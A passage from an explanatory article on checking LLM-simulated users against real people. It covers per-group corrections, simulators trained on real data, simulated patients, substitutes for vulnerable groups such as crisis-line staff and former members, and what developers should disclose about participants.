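A single correction may not suit every group of customers. Suppose the simulation's estimate is 26 points too high for customers who use a screen reader and 6 points too high for an equal number who enlarge the text. Subtracting 16 points corrects the overall average, but leaves the estimate 10 points too high for the first group and 10 points too low for the second. The shop would need a separate correction for each group. It would also need one for each agent it wants to compare, because Lin and colleagues found that a simulated user can change with the agent.

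Finally, the method adjusts the simulation towards the people who supply the reference data. If role-players succeeded on 70 per cent of the shared tasks, the corrected estimate would be 72 per cent, with an interval that looks reasonable. This would be a good estimate of how role-players would do on all 2,000 tasks. Members with assigned goals would improve the estimate, but only real customers can correct for the effect of having a real goal.

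### Simulators built from real people's data

Another approach is to build the simulation from real people's data. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, July 2026) did this for chatbots that play fictional characters. Five paid volunteers, speaking as themselves, chatted with characters they liked and rated their satisfaction as they went, which produced 5,133 rated turns. The researchers then trained a separate simulator on each person's messages.

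Each simulator was tested on conversations by the same person that it hadn't been trained on. At each point in a conversation, a judge saw the person's real next message and a simulated one and had to pick the human's. The judge picked the simulated message 56 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected if the two were indistinguishable. When the simulator had only a written profile of the person, the judge picked its message 24 per cent of the time. Part of that gap could come from the underlying models, because the simulators with written profiles ran on a different one.

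This is a much better reference than a role-player, but the check covers only single messages that continue a real conversation. The researchers then had the five simulators hold whole conversations with 16 chatbots and scored the results. The volunteers didn't rate all 16 themselves, so nobody knows whether they would have preferred the chatbots that scored highest. Five people are also too few to represent any larger group.

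Stanford's HumanLM project shows how a simulator can seem to improve when its replies are compared with another model's. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua used the same method to train one model on 10,000 machine-written replies to online posts and another on about 10,000 real ones. The training score, which measured similarity to the reference replies, rose steadily for the model trained on machine-written replies and hardly moved for the one trained on real replies.

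Machine-written replies were easy for a different language model to predict, while real ones varied far more, with some people mocking the post instead of agreeing or disagreeing with it. A developer who had looked only at the first model would have declared success. The second model's score stayed flat, but this doesn't prove that it learned nothing, because real replies may be too unpredictable for this measure to detect progress.

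The team switched to real data in *HumanLM* (2026), which scores simulators on how well they match a real commenter's beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotions and way of communicating. On news comments, the average score was 8.9 for the untrained model, 6.2 after training it simply to imitate the comments, and 12.7 for the finished simulator.

Records of real people can also supply the facts for a profile. In *The Average Patient*, simulated patients were each given a real person's answers to a depression questionnaire and then interviewed. They recovered half to two thirds of the variation among those people. Simulated patients given only the severity of their depression were much more alike. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), researchers built simulated patients from real family doctors' records and had two senior physicians check that each message fitted the record and sounded plausible. Such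 records make the symptoms realistic, but they don't show how the patient would have described them to a chatbot.

### Groups that can't take part

Some groups shouldn't take part in a test at all. Nobody should expose a suicidal person to an untested chatbot to obtain reference data, or ask a 13-year-old to discuss self-harm with one. Three substitutes come closer to these groups than ordinary role-players do:

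| Substitute | What it preserves | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Past conversations, with consent | Real people, needs and words | Reactions to a new chatbot, and people who refused consent or never wrote |
| Former members, such as 18-year-olds or people who have recovered from a crisis | First-hand experience | What they have forgotten or now see differently, and people who didn't recover |
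| People with long contact, such as parents or crisis-line staff | Knowledge of many members, or of one member over many years | What members hide from them or tell only a chatbot |

Past conversations are the strongest of these because the users in them were not role-playing. A developer can compare simulated messages with the real ones, as Huang did. But if the new chatbot replies differently from the old one, the record no longer shows what the person would have written next. Removing personal details protects people but may remove the evidence that a user was a child.

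Former members are better at recalling facts, such as which apps they used, than at reproducing how they wrote while in distress. Developers could measure part of this loss of accuracy on a harmless task by comparing, with parental consent, how 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds ask for help with homework. If the two groups differ, former teenagers are a doubtful reference for anything more serious. Similar homework requests wouldn't rule out a difference when the subject is self-harm.

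The Imitation Game suggests that people can learn to speak like a group through long contact with it. But parents may know least about the conversations a teenager has with a chatbot in secret. Crisis-line staff hear from people who decided to call, who may describe their situation more openly than those who didn't call would.

Researchers often use actors as a last resort. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with actors playing patients with breathing problems, because privacy rules make real consultations hard to obtain. The actors averaged 12.9 words per reply, while the models averaged between 11.8 and 89.7. This comparison identifies models that talk far too much, but it can't show that 12.9 words is right for someone who is really short of breath.

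Expert ratings have a similar limit, even when the experts agree. In *Beyond Prompt* (2026), human evaluators rated how well each simulated patient showed its intended cognitive impairment, and they agreed closely (0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement).

### When role-players are enough

A simulator's purpose determines what it has to match, as *Sim4IA-Bench* (2025) points out. If a medical school wants simulated patients to replace the actors in its lessons, actors are the right reference, at least for showing that students get the same practice. If a shop wants to know how American adults word a refund request, ordinary crowdworkers are an adequate reference, because the assigned goal probably has little effect on their spelling or sentence length.

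Role-players are also enough to reject a simulator for a fault that pretending can't explain, or to check whether a refund button works. If a study with real customers has shown that role-players come close to the human ceiling on a measure, the shop can use them for later checks of that measure on similar tasks. It should repeat the study when its agent or customers change substantially.

### What to disclose about the people in a check

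Readers can judge a comparison with people only if they know who those people were and what they were doing. A developer who publishes one should therefore state:

- which target group the results are meant to apply to, and how many participants belonged to it
- how the researchers established membership, and whether participants knew what would qualify them
- whether participants had their own goal, and what they stood to gain or lose
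- the exact instructions that people and models received
- how many people and conversations the researchers excluded, and why
- who supplied the human ceiling
- the results for each measure and subgroup, with their uncertainty
- whether anyone used the same human data to improve the simulator

Much of this fits in one sentence, such as "We compared our simulated customers with 150 sighted adults who pretended to have low vision and to want a refund." Readers can see from this that nobody in the target group took part. They couldn't learn that from "We validated our simulated customers with 150 real users", which could describe any of the groups in the shop's study.
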